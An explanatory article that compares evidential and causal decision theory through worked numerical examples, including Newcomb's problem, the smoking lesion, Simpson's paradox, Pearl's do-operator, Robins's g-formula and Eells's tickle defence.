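# Choosing actions under confounding: observed probabilities or a causal graph?

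## What are the two criteria, and where do they disagree?

In most versions of decision theory, an agent that is unsure what will follow from each option should choose the one with the highest expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ in which probabilities they use. EDT uses the probability of an outcome given that the agent acts in a certain way, which an onlooker could estimate from records of people who acted that way. CDT uses the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent were to act that way. The two probabilities are the same in most everyday choices, but they differ when something influences both the choice and the outcome. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about which theory a rational agent should follow.

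### Seeing and setting

Suppose someone recorded for 100 days whether a barometer read low or high each morning and whether a storm had come by evening. On 24 days the reading was low and a storm followed, on 6 it was low with no storm, on 7 it was high and a storm followed, and on 63 it was high with no storm. Dividing these counts by 100 gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of values of the variables. In a decision problem, one of those variables is the agent's own action.

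A conditional probability is the probability of one thing among the cases where another holds. Of the 30 mornings when the instrument read low, 24 ended in a storm, so P(storm | low) = 0.8, where the bar means "given". Of the 70 mornings when it read high, 7 did, so P(storm | high) = 0.1. Both probabilities belong to the observational distribution because nobody had tampered with the instrument. For actions, the observational distribution contains the probabilities that hold when people choose as they naturally would.

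Now the householder opens the case and pushes the needle down to "low". The chance of a storm stays at 31 in 100. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which means setting a variable in a way that cuts it off from its usual causes. The barometer example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (1994, online 2013) contrasts "I have observed the reading to be x" with "I set the reading to x" and points out that the two can't be distinguished using ordinary conditional probability. He therefore writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody deliberately holds X at x. Probabilities of this sort form the interventional distribution. In the notebook example, P(storm | do(low)) and P(storm | do(high)) are both 0.31.

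The two distributions differ here because air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A causal graph uses arrows to show direct causal influence, so it has one arrow from pressure to reading, one from pressure to storm, and none between reading and storm. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable (for example, the reading equals the pressure plus instrument error) and probabilities for the background factors that the graph leaves out. In Pearl's treatment, do(x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this means erasing the arrows that point into X.

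A confounder is a common cause of an action and an outcome. For example, cold weather makes people wear gloves and helps flu spread, so people wearing gloves have more flu, although gloves do not cause it.

Exchangeability is the judgement that a new case can be treated as one more draw from the cases already seen. A baker who has sold out by noon on most Saturdays expects to do so next Saturday too, unless it is a public holiday and past Saturdays are no longer a guide.

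### The two formulas

Here a is an action, o is an outcome, and U(a, o) is the utility of the pair, a number that measures how much the agent wants that outcome together with that action. Σ means the sum over all possible outcomes.

Evidential value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(a, o)

Causal value of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(a, o)

The evidential criterion is to choose the action with the highest evidential value, and the causal criterion is to choose the one with the highest causal value. Both lines use the same utilities, so any disagreement must come from the "do" operator.

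To see when the two agree, let z stand for the direct causes of the action. The two probabilities then break up as follows, with the sums now running over the values of z:

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | a, z) × P(z | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | a, z) × P(z)

The first factor is the same in both lines because, as Pearl shows, once the action and its direct causes are known, learning whether the action arose naturally or by intervention gives no further information about the outcome. The lines differ only in how they weight the causes. The first uses P(z | a), since seeing an action gives information about what led to it, while the second uses P(z), since imposing an action gives no such information. If the causes of the action are related to the outcome only through the action, P(o | a, z) equals P(o | a), the weights add up to one, and both lines reduce to P(o | a). This happens when the action and outcome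 have no common cause and the outcome does not itself influence the action. The two criteria then rank the options in the same way.

The two criteria can agree, as when a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who mistakenly reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, forgetting that studying changes his chance of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a numerical version, in which the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. If studying and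 passing have no common cause, these are both the evidential and the causal values. But if conscientious students study more and would also do better even without studying, then studying does not cause all of the gap between 90% and 20%, and the causal values have to be calculated separately.

The two criteria usually agree. In a handout for a talk, the philosopher James Joyce (2009) explains that acts typically indicate outcomes only to the extent that they promote or hinder them, and he names common-cause situations as the exception. Exceptions are easy to construct, because wherever the causal probabilities differ from the conditional ones, a suitable choice of utilities will make the two criteria favour different actions (*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, 2009). A decision in which the action is evidence about something it does not cause is called a Newcomb-style problem,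 after the most famous example.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, knows that the predictor is usually right, and cares only about money.

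| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two, and let utility be proportional to dollars. Given that the agent one-boxes, the chance that the opaque box is full is R. Given that the agent two-boxes, it is 1 − R. The evidential values are therefore:

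One box: R × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

At R = 0.9 this gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. At R = 0.95, the accuracy used in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the values are $950,000 and $51,000. The two values are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, or R = 0.5005. One-boxing has the higher evidential value at any accuracy above that.

So the predictor can be far from infallible. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book is the standard source of the evidential rule, stresses in his later chapter *Decision* that one-boxing is better under that rule whenever the probability of finding the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, that difference is 2R − 1, so R only has to be above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

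For the causal values the accuracy drops out. The predictor filled the box, or did not, before the agent chose, and taking one box or two has no influence on what is already inside. Write p for the probability that the box is full, as the agent judges it before choosing. Then P(full | do(one box)) and P(full | do(both)) both equal p, and the values are:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

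On the causal criterion, two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the value of p, so an agent should take both boxes whether it is almost sure that the million is there or almost sure that it isn't.

Putting two values of p side by side brings out where the disagreement lies.

| Chance that the opaque box is full | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

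The causal criterion compares the figures within each row, where the right-hand figure is always $1,000 larger. With R = 0.9, the evidential criterion compares the $900,000 at the top left with the $101,000 at the bottom right, because choosing differently would be evidence of being in a different row. Both sides accept the figures in the table. Defenders of two-boxing point out that the second box adds $1,000 in either state, and defenders of one-boxing point to the record of one-boxers who left with a million dollars.

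The confounder is whatever makes the predictor accurate. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the demon scanned the agent's brain the night before, so the same brain state causes both the forecast and the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a common cause of this kind a noncontentious way of filling in the story.

### The smoking lesion

Many people find one-boxing attractive, but the next case tends to draw people toward the other criterion. In an imagined world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two are correlated only because a certain lesion both inclines people to smoke and tends to give them cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion, and she would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer. Should she smoke?

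*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which credits the problem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, gives it the same stakes as Newcomb's problem, with smoking worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping death from cancer worth $1,000,000. The payoff table is the same as before, with "no cancer" in place of "full box" and "smoke" in place of "take both". By the evidential criterion, she should abstain if the chance of escaping cancer is more than 0.001 higher given abstaining than given smoking. By the causal criterion, she should smoke, because smoking adds $1,000 and does not change her chance of cancer.

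The story has a real ancestor. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Tobacco companies promoted this explanation as well, on the assumption, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, that people who believed it would go on smoking. (Smoking does in fact cause lung cancer. The puzzle asks only what someone who accepted the hypothesis ought to do.)

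Jeffrey worked Fisher's hypothesis through with figures that show how a gene can produce the whole correlation. Suppose 30% of smokers carry the bad variant. Carriers continue to smoke with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For the rest the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. In a population of 2,000 smokers the expected counts are these:

| | Continue | of whom get cancer | Quit | of whom get cancer |
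|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad variant (600 people) | 540 | 108 | 60 | 12 |
| Good variant (1,400 people) | 700 | 7 | 700 | 7 |
| Everyone | 1,240 | 115 | 760 | 19 |

In the bottom row, 9.3% of those who continue smoking get cancer, against 2.5% of those who quit. Among carriers of the gene, the rate is 20% for both those who continue and those who quit, and among non-carriers it is 1% for both. Conditioning on the gene therefore removes the correlation between smoking and cancer, which is what it means to say that the gene "screens off" smoking from cancer.

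Getting a decision from the table requires utilities. Jeffrey's results follow from utilities of 100 for smoking without cancer, 95 for quitting without cancer, 1 for smoking with cancer and 0 for quitting with cancer. The evidential value of continuing is then about 90.8 and that of quitting about 92.6, so the smoker should quit. For the causal values, the smoker's chance of cancer is 134 in 2,000, or 6.7%, under either action. The causal value of continuing is about 93.4 and that of quitting about 88.6, so the smoker should continue, even though the population and the utilities are the same.

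Here the causal answer has wide support. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses the smoking lesion as its running example because it is relatively uncontroversial, and describes Newcomb's problem as far more controversial. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* presents medical cases of this type as those where intuition most favors CDT. Even Jeffrey grants that a smoker who accepted Fisher's hypothesis would be foolish to quit, though he doubts that such a smoker faces a genuine decision.

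One-boxing and smoking are the answers many people find natural in the two problems, and *Functional Decision Theory* maintains that an agent who gives both can also be expected to end up best off. But neither criterion recommends both in the problems as stated. The evidential agent one-boxes and abstains, while the causal agent two-boxes and smokes. One evidential reply is that the smoking lesion is under-described. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses the suggestion that a smoker who can feel the craving already has the evidence that smoking would otherwise provide.

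An agent can apply the causal criterion while uncertain about the graph. In a letter of May 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that a genetic disposition explains the link between smoking and cancer and that smoking causes cancer (Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*). He can average the causal values over the two hypotheses. With the utilities above, continuing to smoke is about 4.7 better than quitting if the gene explains the whole link and about 1.8 worse if smoking does. At even odds he should still smoke. If he gives the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer a probability above roughly 0.72, he should quit, and the two criteria agree again.

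### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The smoker who applies the 9.3% and 2.5% in the bottom row to herself is using what one could call frequentist reasoning. She treats herself as one more member of a population with known frequencies, so she takes the cancer rate among people who continue as her own risk if she continues. To do this, she has to choose a reference class, the group of cases whose frequencies she applies to herself, and assume that she is exchangeable with its members.

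In statistics, though, "frequentist" has a narrower meaning. Frequentists hold that a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over many repetitions, while Bayesians hold that it is a degree of belief, which a person can have about an event that will happen only once. By that standard, the best-known form of EDT, Jeffrey's, is Bayesian. Jeffrey uses personal probabilities throughout, rather than frequencies in a population. The agent starts from her own prior beliefs, supposes that she takes the action, and asks how desirable the world would then look. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise writes both criteria in terms of the agent's credences, or degrees of belief.

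The dispute between the two criteria is therefore separate from the one between frequentists and Bayesians. A statistician who takes P(recovery | do(drug)) from the recovery rates in a randomised trial is using frequencies for a causal purpose, and Stalnaker's undecided smoker uses degrees of belief for the same purpose. The difference between frequencies and degrees of belief matters particularly for EDT, because an evidential agent who knows something about herself that the records omit, such as how strong her craving is, may have conditional beliefs quite unlike the frequencies in the table. The 9.3% is her conditional probability only if she regards herself as a typical case.

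### Where the criteria came from

Jeffrey published the evidential rule in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, in a framework he had developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It made no use of causal influence. Newcomb's problem, which was already in circulation, made this look like a gap. The physicist William Newcomb had devised the problem, and it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend, according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles were expected utility, which most philosophers then knew in Jeffrey's version, and dominance, the rule that an agent should take an option that is better in every possible state. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, but asked the reader to imagine having "enormous confidence"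 in its forecasts.

Stalnaker first sketched a remedy in his letter. He proposed keeping expected utility but replacing P(outcome | action) with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen." He argued that an action can be evidence for a good state without contributing to it, and that such evidence is not a reason to act. Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the idea in print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* and distinguished evidential from causal decision theory. They used "value" for how welcome the news of an action would be and "utility" for how well the action serves the agent's goals, and argued that utility should guide choice.

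Skyrms and David Lewis found ways to do without conditional sentences. In their versions, the agent lists hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on her action, judges how good the action would be under each, and averages these values, weighted by how probable she finds each hypothesis. Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988) describes the noncausal theory as simple and elegant but not quite right, since in Newcomb problems it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". He also thought that the causal theorists differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions make the same recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions, but not in every special case.

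Pearl's do-operator gives the causal criterion a compact notation and, more usefully, a method of calculation. Given a causal graph and the joint distribution of all its variables, Pearl derives the interventional probabilities by dividing the joint distribution by the probability of the action given its direct causes. The calculation requires the graph, which the joint distribution alone does not generally determine.

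## Why can the same data support opposite actions?

Collecting more data does not remove the need for a causal graph, as a small medical example shows. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979; published as a journal article in 1981) describes 80 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

| | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
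| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Overall, the treated patients recovered more often than the untreated ones, but they recovered less often among both men and women. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed similar tables in 1951, although others had noticed the effect before him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) mentions a real example from early Covid-19 figures, in which a larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. Small samples don't explain the reversal, which remains if, as Lindley and Novick suggest, the reader multiplies all their counts by 10,000.

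The reversal comes from the weights. Each overall rate is an average of the rates for men and women, but men made up three quarters of the treated group and only one quarter of the untreated group:

Treated: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50

Untreated: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40

Men recover far more often than women with or without the treatment, and the treated group had a larger share of men, so it would have had a higher recovery rate even without the treatment. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the treatment and been reluctant to give it to women, whose prospects were already poor.

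When a new patient arrives, if recovery has a utility of 1 and anything else 0, the value of each option is the probability of recovery. A doctor who takes P(recovery | treatment) from the bottom row will treat. But she would withhold the treatment if she learned the patient's sex, whether the patient was a man or a woman. Novick later called this combination ridiculous, as Pearl recounts in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013).

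### Two graphs for one table

Suppose that sex influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers, and that the treatment also influences recovery. Write s for sex, t for treatment and r for recovery. The joint distribution then splits into one factor for each variable, given its direct causes:

P(s, t, r) = P(s) × P(t | s) × P(r | t, s)

Setting the treatment erases the arrow from sex to treatment, so the middle factor drops out. Summing what remains over the two sexes gives the adjustment formula:

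P(r | do(t)) = Σ P(r | t, s) × P(s)

Half of the 80 patients are men, so both averages now use equal weights:

Treated: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

Untreated: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

By the causal criterion, the doctor should withhold the treatment.

Next, keep every number and change the labels. Let the third variable be blood pressure, measured after the treatment, with "normal" in place of "men" and "low" in place of "women". Thirty of the 40 treated patients end up with normal pressure, against 10 of the 40 untreated ones, and in this story the treatment is the reason. Writing b for blood pressure, the factors are:

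P(t, b, r) = P(t) × P(b | t) × P(r | t, b)

No arrow enters the treatment, so setting it removes only P(t). The sum over b is then:

P(r | do(t)) = Σ P(r | t, b) × P(b | t) = P(r | t)

The doctor should use the overall recovery rates, 0.50 with the treatment and 0.40 without, and treat. At any given blood pressure, the treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points. But it also raises the share of patients with normal pressure from a quarter to three quarters, and normal pressure adds 40 points to a patient's chance. That increase of half the patients adds 20 points to the overall rate, for a net gain of 10. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure would hide this benefit because it holds fixed one of the two routes by which the treatment affects recovery, as Pearl explains in *Simpson's Paradox* (2011).

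The blood-pressure example has no confounder, so a reversal in a table does not by itself show that one exists. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue more generally in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding cannot explain every case of the paradox.

The data cannot show which graph is right. For any two variables, P(s) × P(t | s) = P(t) × P(s | t), since both equal P(s, t). In the table, half the patients are men and three quarters of the men took the treatment, so treated men are three eighths of the total. Starting from treatment gives the same fraction, because half the patients took it and three quarters of those were men. Both graphs can therefore reproduce all eight cells of the table exactly, and could still do so with millions of patients. When the variable is sex, people reject the second graph because they already know, independently of the table, that the drug doesn't change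 anyone's sex.

Pearl uses the same piece of knowledge to explain why the reversal seems impossible to people. If a drug lowers the chance of recovery for men and for women, and leaves the proportion of men unchanged, the adjustment formula averages the two losses with the same weights whether or not people take the drug. The drug must therefore lower the chance of recovery for people in general. The 50% in the bottom row is still useful for predicting whether a treated patient of unknown sex will recover, because that patient is probably a man and so more likely to recover.

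Pearl gives a graph for which it is a mistake to adjust for everything that came before the treatment and nothing that came after. For example, suppose that a blood test taken before treatment reflects both a patient's diet and one of her genes. Diet also influences whether she takes the treatment, and the gene also influences whether she recovers, but diet and gene are unrelated. The overall recovery rates then give the true effect of the treatment. Among patients with the same high test result, however, diet and gene are related, because a patient whose diet doesn't explain the result probably has the gene. Adjusting for the test would therefore create a misleading association between treatment and recovery. Pearl compares this with two coin tosses, which are independent until somebody reports that at least one came up tails.

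A variable with two arrows pointing into it, like the blood test, is a collider. Adjusting for a common cause blocks a path that runs through it, but a collider already blocks the path through it, and adjusting for the collider opens that path. Pearl's back-door criterion accounts for both cases. Under this criterion, the analyst adjusts for variables that are not effects of the action and that together block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action.

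### Exchangeability or a graph?

Lindley and Novick saw that the same figures could support opposite decisions. Their second example replaced treated and untreated patients with white and black varieties of a plant, men and women with tall and short plants, and recoveries with high yields. They thought a farmer should plant the white variety, although it did worse among both tall and short plants. They used exchangeability to explain why this case differed from the medical one.

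Patients or plants are exchangeable in some quantity, such as recovery, if the joint probabilities for that quantity stay the same however one reorders them. The doctor may judge a new patient exchangeable in recovery with earlier patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. She can then use the rates in the top two rows of the table. If she doesn't know the patient's sex, she also needs the probability that the patient is a man, given that she treats. Based on the records, this would be 0.75. Lindley and Novick reply that she may judge her decision to be unrelated to the unknown sex, and so use 0.5. The probability of recovery is then 0.40 with treatment and 0.50 without. The farmer knows that a plant's height results from its variety. He can treat the next white plant as exchangeable with earlier white plants in height and yield together, so he can use the overall rates.

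They considered framing this in terms of causes but declined, citing "formidable difficulties of definition". Pearl objects that their argument relies on causal beliefs anyway. The patients in the records got the treatment through a process that favoured men, whereas the new patient will get it because a doctor decides to give it. Whether the old rates apply to the new patient is a causal question, because it depends on what else changes when the process changes.

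He also finds a gap in the argument for using 0.5. The doctor's decision has no connection with the patient's unknown sex, but it also has none with a future blood pressure that nobody can yet measure. If she used 0.5 there too, she would get 0.40 against 0.50 and wrongly withhold a useful drug. The two cases differ because the treatment changes blood pressure but not sex.

This objection is persuasive because Lindley and Novick themselves tell experimenters to worry about factors that exist before the allocation, such as sex, but not about factors that the allocation influences, such as height. According to Pearl, Lindley came to regret avoiding causal language. Exchangeability is still useful for stating what must be true of the new patient for the old rates to apply to her. But in both examples, the reason to believe it holds is an assumption about what causes what.

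In *Comment*, the statistician Ronald Christensen (2014) tries to do without either idea by predicting from whatever one knows at the time of the choice. The doctor can know the patient's sex, so she should use the separate rates for men and women, but she should use the overall rates when the data are split by blood pressure after treatment, because she can't know that in advance. If the patient's sex is unknown, the answer depends on how the data were gathered. Christensen notices that every combination of sex and treatment contains a multiple of ten patients, and infers that somebody probably fixed the group sizes in advance. The treated group would then be 75% men because of the study's design, and the doctor should weight the rates for each sex by that sex's share of the population.

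Christensen's procedure gives the right answer in both original cases but would give the wrong one with the blood test. The test result is available before the choice, but the recovery rates among patients with the same result combine the effect of the treatment with the association between diet and gene.

### A doctor who responds to vital signs

When treatment takes place in stages, a single variable can be both a confounder and an effect of treatment. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, has put such a case to defenders of the evidential criterion. HIV patients who receive antiretroviral drugs die more often than those who do not, because doctors give the drugs to the sickest patients. In Shpitser's version, an initial treatment, a0, is randomly assigned. A doctor later checks the patient's vital signs, l, and decides whether to give a follow-up treatment, a1. The outcome,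 y, is whether the patient lives or dies. A hidden health factor, h, influences both the vital signs and the outcome.

In an invented example, half of 800 patients are frail and half are robust, but nobody records which. Without treatment, 60% of the frail and 20% of the robust die; with both treatments, 50% and 10% die. Giving everyone both treatments would therefore cut the death rate from 40% to 30%.

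The initial treatment also improves vital signs. Without it, all of the frail patients and half of the robust ones have bad signs. With it, half of the frail and none of the robust do. The doctor gives the follow-up treatment to 90% of patients with bad signs and 10% of those with good signs. The expected counts for patients who got both treatments or neither are:

| | Bad vital signs, died | Good vital signs, died | All, died |
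|---|---|---|---|
| Both treatments | 45 of 90 (50%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) |
| Neither | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 32 of 120 (26.7%) |

The drugs look deadly in the last column, which contains P(y | a0, a1), because the doctor's policy gave both treatments mostly to frail patients. Of the 120 patients who got both, 100 are frail, compared with 20 of the 120 who got neither.

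The obvious repair is to adjust for vital signs, in the way that adjusting for sex worked in Simpson's table. Half of the 800 patients have bad signs, so the ordinary formula gives:

Both treatments: 0.5 × 0.500 + 0.5 × 0.233 = 0.367

Neither: 0.5 × 0.467 + 0.5 × 0.200 = 0.333

The gap is smaller, but it is still in the wrong direction. Vital signs are a collider, since both the initial treatment and hidden health influence them. A patient with bad signs despite the initial treatment must be frail, while a third of those with bad signs and no initial treatment are robust. Matching patients on vital signs therefore compares frailer people with healthier ones. The equal weights are also wrong, because patients who had the initial treatment are less likely to have bad signs.

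The correct formula comes from the same recipe as before. The factors of the joint distribution are:

P(h) × P(a0) × P(l | a0, h) × P(a1 | a0, l) × P(y | a0, a1, h)

Setting both treatments removes P(a0) and P(a1 | a0, l). Summing over l and h leaves:

P(y | do(a0, a1)) = Σ over l and h of P(h) × P(l | a0, h) × P(y | a0, a1, h)

The hidden factor has to go, since there is no record of it. Two features of the story make this possible.

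1. Chance decided the initial treatment, so h is independent of a0, and P(h) × P(l | a0, h) equals P(l | a0) × P(h | a0, l).
2. The doctor's decision depended on nothing but a0 and l, so once those are known, learning a1 gives no more information about h. This means that P(h | a0, l) equals P(h | a0, l, a1).

With these substitutions, the sum over h becomes Σ P(h | a0, l, a1) × P(y | a0, a1, h), which is simply P(y | a0, l, a1). What remains is the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986:

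P(y | do(a0, a1)) = Σ P(y | a0, l, a1) × P(l | a0)

It differs from ordinary adjustment only in its last factor, which is P(l | a0) rather than P(l). A quarter of patients have bad signs after the initial treatment, and three quarters have them without it, so:

Both treatments: 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.75 × 0.233 = 0.30

Neither: 0.75 × 0.467 + 0.25 × 0.200 = 0.40

These are the true death rates, calculated only from quantities the hospital had recorded. An agent who compared the raw death rates would withhold drugs that save lives. Evidentialists reply that past patients are the wrong reference class in that case.

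Economists ran into a similar problem with public policy. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo studied models in which consumption and income depend on each other. He showed that a line fitted to past figures for the two does not give the relation that would hold if a government set income through taxes and spending. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people act on what they expect a government to do, so a pattern of behaviour estimated under one policy can disappear under another. For example, high inflation had often gone together with low unemployment, but a government that kept inflation high on purpose could not rely on low unemployment, because firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. Lucas's argument also applies to causal models that leave out people's expectations, because a new policy may alter equations that the do-operator does not change.

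### What the missing arrows assume

Each of these calculations depends on the graph being right to leave out certain arrows. Adjusting for sex gives the effect of the treatment only if treatment and recovery have no other common cause. Suppose the doctor had given the treatment mainly to the most severely ill patients within each sex. The treatment might then help both men and women despite the 10-point deficit in each row.

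Simply adjusting for as many variables as possible isn't safe either. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers. Within every age group, however, smokers get lower grades, and within every combination of age and parental income they get higher grades again. Adjusting for more variables could keep reversing the result, and without causal knowledge an analyst can't know where to stop.

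If treatment and recovery may have an unmeasured common cause, the data on the 80 patients in Simpson's table don't settle whether the treatment helps or harms. A quarter of the patients took the treatment and recovered. Half went untreated, and anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered if treated. P(recovery | do(treatment)) could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. By the same reasoning, the probability of recovery without treatment could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70.

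Data can sometimes count against a graph that leaves out an arrow. If the treatment worked only by changing blood pressure, patients with the same blood pressure would recover equally often with or without treatment. The table has a 10-point gap in both groups, which in a large sample would rule that graph out. But more than one graph can pass such a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a variable that carries the whole effect of a treatment can produce the same pattern of independence as a common cause of treatment and outcome. Both graphs for Simpson's table have an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither implies an independence to test.

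Randomisation can justify leaving an arrow out of the graph, because a coin toss has no connection with the patient's health. Lindley and Novick consider randomisation useful but not essential. They rely on the judgement that nothing else varies with the treatment, and a random mechanism makes that judgement easy for other people to share. Christensen, however, holds that it is unsafe to infer causation without a randomised experiment.

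In the HIV example, only the initial treatment was randomized. The g-formula also assumes there is no arrow from hidden health to the follow-up treatment. If the doctor treated frail-looking patients more often, those who got the follow-up treatment would be frailer than others with the same vital signs, and the formula would overstate the death rate under treatment. The mistake could not be detected from the hospital's records, because any joint distribution of the four recorded variables is compatible with the graph that omits the arrow. To find out whether the arrow belongs there, one would have to ask how the doctor decides.

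## Can conditional probabilities give the causal answer without a graph?

An evidentialist can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the doctor needs a causal graph. The doctor knows things that aren't in the hospital's records, including how she is making this decision. Evidentialists argue that if she takes into account everything she knows, ordinary conditional probabilities will give her the right answer in the medical cases.

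Part of the appeal of using only probabilities is that the concepts are clearer. Two things are probabilistically independent when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. By contrast, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, many people think causal influence is poorly defined, and Bertrand Russell objected to the very word "cause".

### Whom should the agent compare herself with?

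In an argument he later retracted, the blogger Qiaochu Yuan described the usual misuse of EDT as selection bias, or drawing conclusions from an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that people who throw away working watches are richer on average than people who keep them. A woman who reads this and throws away her own watch has no reason to expect to be rich. She did it because of a statistic, whereas the people in the sample threw theirs away because they could afford new ones.

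Yuan applied the same reasoning to the smoking lesion. If everyone followed the simple evidential rule and nobody knew whether they had the lesion, they would all learn that smokers have it more often and abstain. But then there would be no smokers to produce the correlation. Anyone who did smoke must be following another rule or know something about her own lesion, so she doesn't belong in the others' reference class. If the agents compare themselves only with one another, smoking is no longer a sign of the lesion and they have no reason to abstain.

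This is a good reason to doubt that the frequencies for smokers in general apply to a careful evidential agent, but it doesn't show which ones do apply to her. Yuan could only suggest that she look at sufficiently similar agents in sufficiently similar circumstances.

Shpitser replies that choosing the right reference class requires causal knowledge, even if it isn't called that. Any two patients differ in countless ways, and a doctor ignores most of them. She considers how sick they were because sickness affects both who gets the drugs and who dies, so she is looking for confounders. In his view, EDT may use only the joint distribution of the recorded variables, and a method that uses anything more is CDT.

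Jeffrey's theory imposes no restriction that tight, since an agent's degrees of belief can draw on any evidence. A doctor who follows the theory could even get the right death rates in Shpitser's HIV example by deciding in two stages and conditioning each time on what she had observed so far. But to use the old records this way, she would have to know what influenced earlier doctors' choices, specifically that they based the follow-up treatment only on the initial treatment and the vital signs.

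### The tickle defence

In 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed a more specific way for an agent to condition on facts about herself. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge, or "tickle", to smoke. The agent notices the urge before she decides, and she should then raise her estimate of the chance that she has the lesion. The urge screens off smoking from the lesion, which means that people with the same urge are equally likely to have the lesion whether or not they smoke. Smoking therefore gives her no further information about whether she has it.

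In an invented population of 1,000 people, half feel the urge:

| | Smoke | of whom have the lesion | Abstain | of whom have the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge (500 people) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| No urge (500 people) | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. As before, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. She feels the urge, so she should use the top row, where her chance of cancer is 50% whether or not she smokes. The evidential value of smoking is then $501,000 and that of abstaining is $500,000, so she should smoke, as CDT also recommends. If she used the bottom row instead, the evidential value of smoking would be 0.58 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $581,000 and that of abstaining would be $820,000,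 so she would abstain.

Feeling the urge to smoke raises her chance of having the lesion from 30% to 50%. Once she has felt it, abstaining doesn't lower that chance. In the causal graph, the urge lies on the path between the lesion and smoking. Conditioning on the urge therefore has the same effect as conditioning on the lesion itself, as Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*.

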